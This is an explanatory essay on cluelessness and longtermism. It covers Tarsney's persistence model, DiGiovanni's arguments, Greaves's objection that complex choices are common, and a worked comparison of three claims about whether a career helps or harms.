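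One version of the model assumes that humanity stays on Earth and stops growing. The other assumes that humanity settles other star systems and that the value of civilisation grows with the cube of time, as *Summary* explains. Halving *r* doubles the project's long-run value in the simplest form of the first version and multiplies it by about 16 in the second.

Tarsney's main result is that the case for longtermism looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value and doesn't mind relying on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. But on some plausible views about the world, the case depends heavily on those probabilities. Suppose a project's effect will almost certainly last 100 years, but has a one in a million chance of lasting a billion years. The effect lasts 1,100 years on average, and about 91% of that average comes from the one in a million chance.

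The model is a good answer to the claim that all effects fade over time. It doesn't help determine whether a project does good or harm, because it assumes the project makes things better. If a researcher can't tell whether her work raises or lowers the risk of extinction, and its effects persist, the possible harm would last as long as the possible good.

In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Joanna Burch-Brown argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so people have good reason to follow them even when they can't trace the effects of each act. DiGiovanni doubts that a pattern's small-scale success is a reliable guide to its effects on the whole future, because whatever made it work before could mislead us in unfamiliar conditions.

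### Leaving it to people who know more

A more cautious researcher might avoid betting on any particular view of the future. She could save money, train people, study the question, or promote wisdom and cooperation, and let her successors decide once they understand more.

Whether this helps depends on how well the successors would choose. If the stakes are equal and the chance that they use her resources well is between 52% and 60%, the expected value of saving ranges from +0.04 to +0.20, so saving beats doing nothing at every probability in the range. If the range starts at 48%, the lowest expected value is −0.04 and she is clueless again. DiGiovanni thinks this approach fails for the same reasons as the others, because nobody can predict who will control the resources or what they will do. He also thinks it plausible that much more evidence would eventually make some acts comparable, but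 that this evidence would be very hard to get.

Schmied, commenting on DiGiovanni's post, was unconvinced that the possible harms of promoting wisdom and cooperation could outweigh the intuitive benefits. This is reasonable, since knowing more usually helps people get what they want. But the argument is weaker for training and fundraising, because these give people power whether or not they have become wiser.

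### Everyone has the same problem

Greaves points out that complex cases are very common. When a government decides whether to go to war, or a person decides whether to have children or give up caffeine, there are reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people make these decisions without much distress. She suggests that either the worry about charities is excessive or her three conditions don't fully explain it.

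DiGiovanni replies that ordinary decisions are different because people understand how the relevant things work and have often succeeded at similar decisions. Their comparisons don't depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. But this reply holds only if people judge a decision by ordinary goals. Someone choosing between two jobs may know which will make her happier without having any idea which is better for the universe.

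Cluelessness is therefore no reason for a longtermist researcher to quit. If she became a teacher instead, her pupils would go on to have careers and children, and the effects on the far future would be just as hard to predict.

### Three different conclusions

People often say nobody knows whether longtermist work helps or harms, but they may mean different things. Suppose a career would either save a million lives or cause a million deaths.

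| Claim about the career | Chance that it helps | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| It will probably do harm | 40% | −200,000 |
| Its sign is close to a coin toss | 51% | +20,000 |
| Its sign has no single probability | 45% to 55% | −100,000 to +100,000 |

None of the arguments about cluelessness supports the first claim. Someone who truly can't compare two careers has no more reason to call either one harmful than beneficial. Showing that a career is likely to do harm requires evidence about a particular route.

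Karnofsky and Wiblin made the second claim when they gave odds. Even if it is true, the case for going ahead can be strong, as long as the possible good and harm are the same size.

If the third claim is right, higher stakes don't help, because they widen the range in both directions. Adding an ordinary benefit doesn't help either. If the career would also save 800 people from malaria for certain, the range shifts to between −99,200 and +100,800, which still includes both harm and benefit. DiGiovanni's version, the most extreme, applies this reasoning to every choice anyone makes.

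A milder version, in which the width of the range depends on the project, is easier to accept. Some ranges then lie entirely above or below the break-even point. If publishing a method for making a dangerous virus has a 5% to 20% chance of helping, its expected value with equal stakes is between −0.9 and −0.6, so publishing is a bad idea at every probability in the range. A researcher can therefore know that she shouldn't publish the method even if she is clueless about most of her other work.
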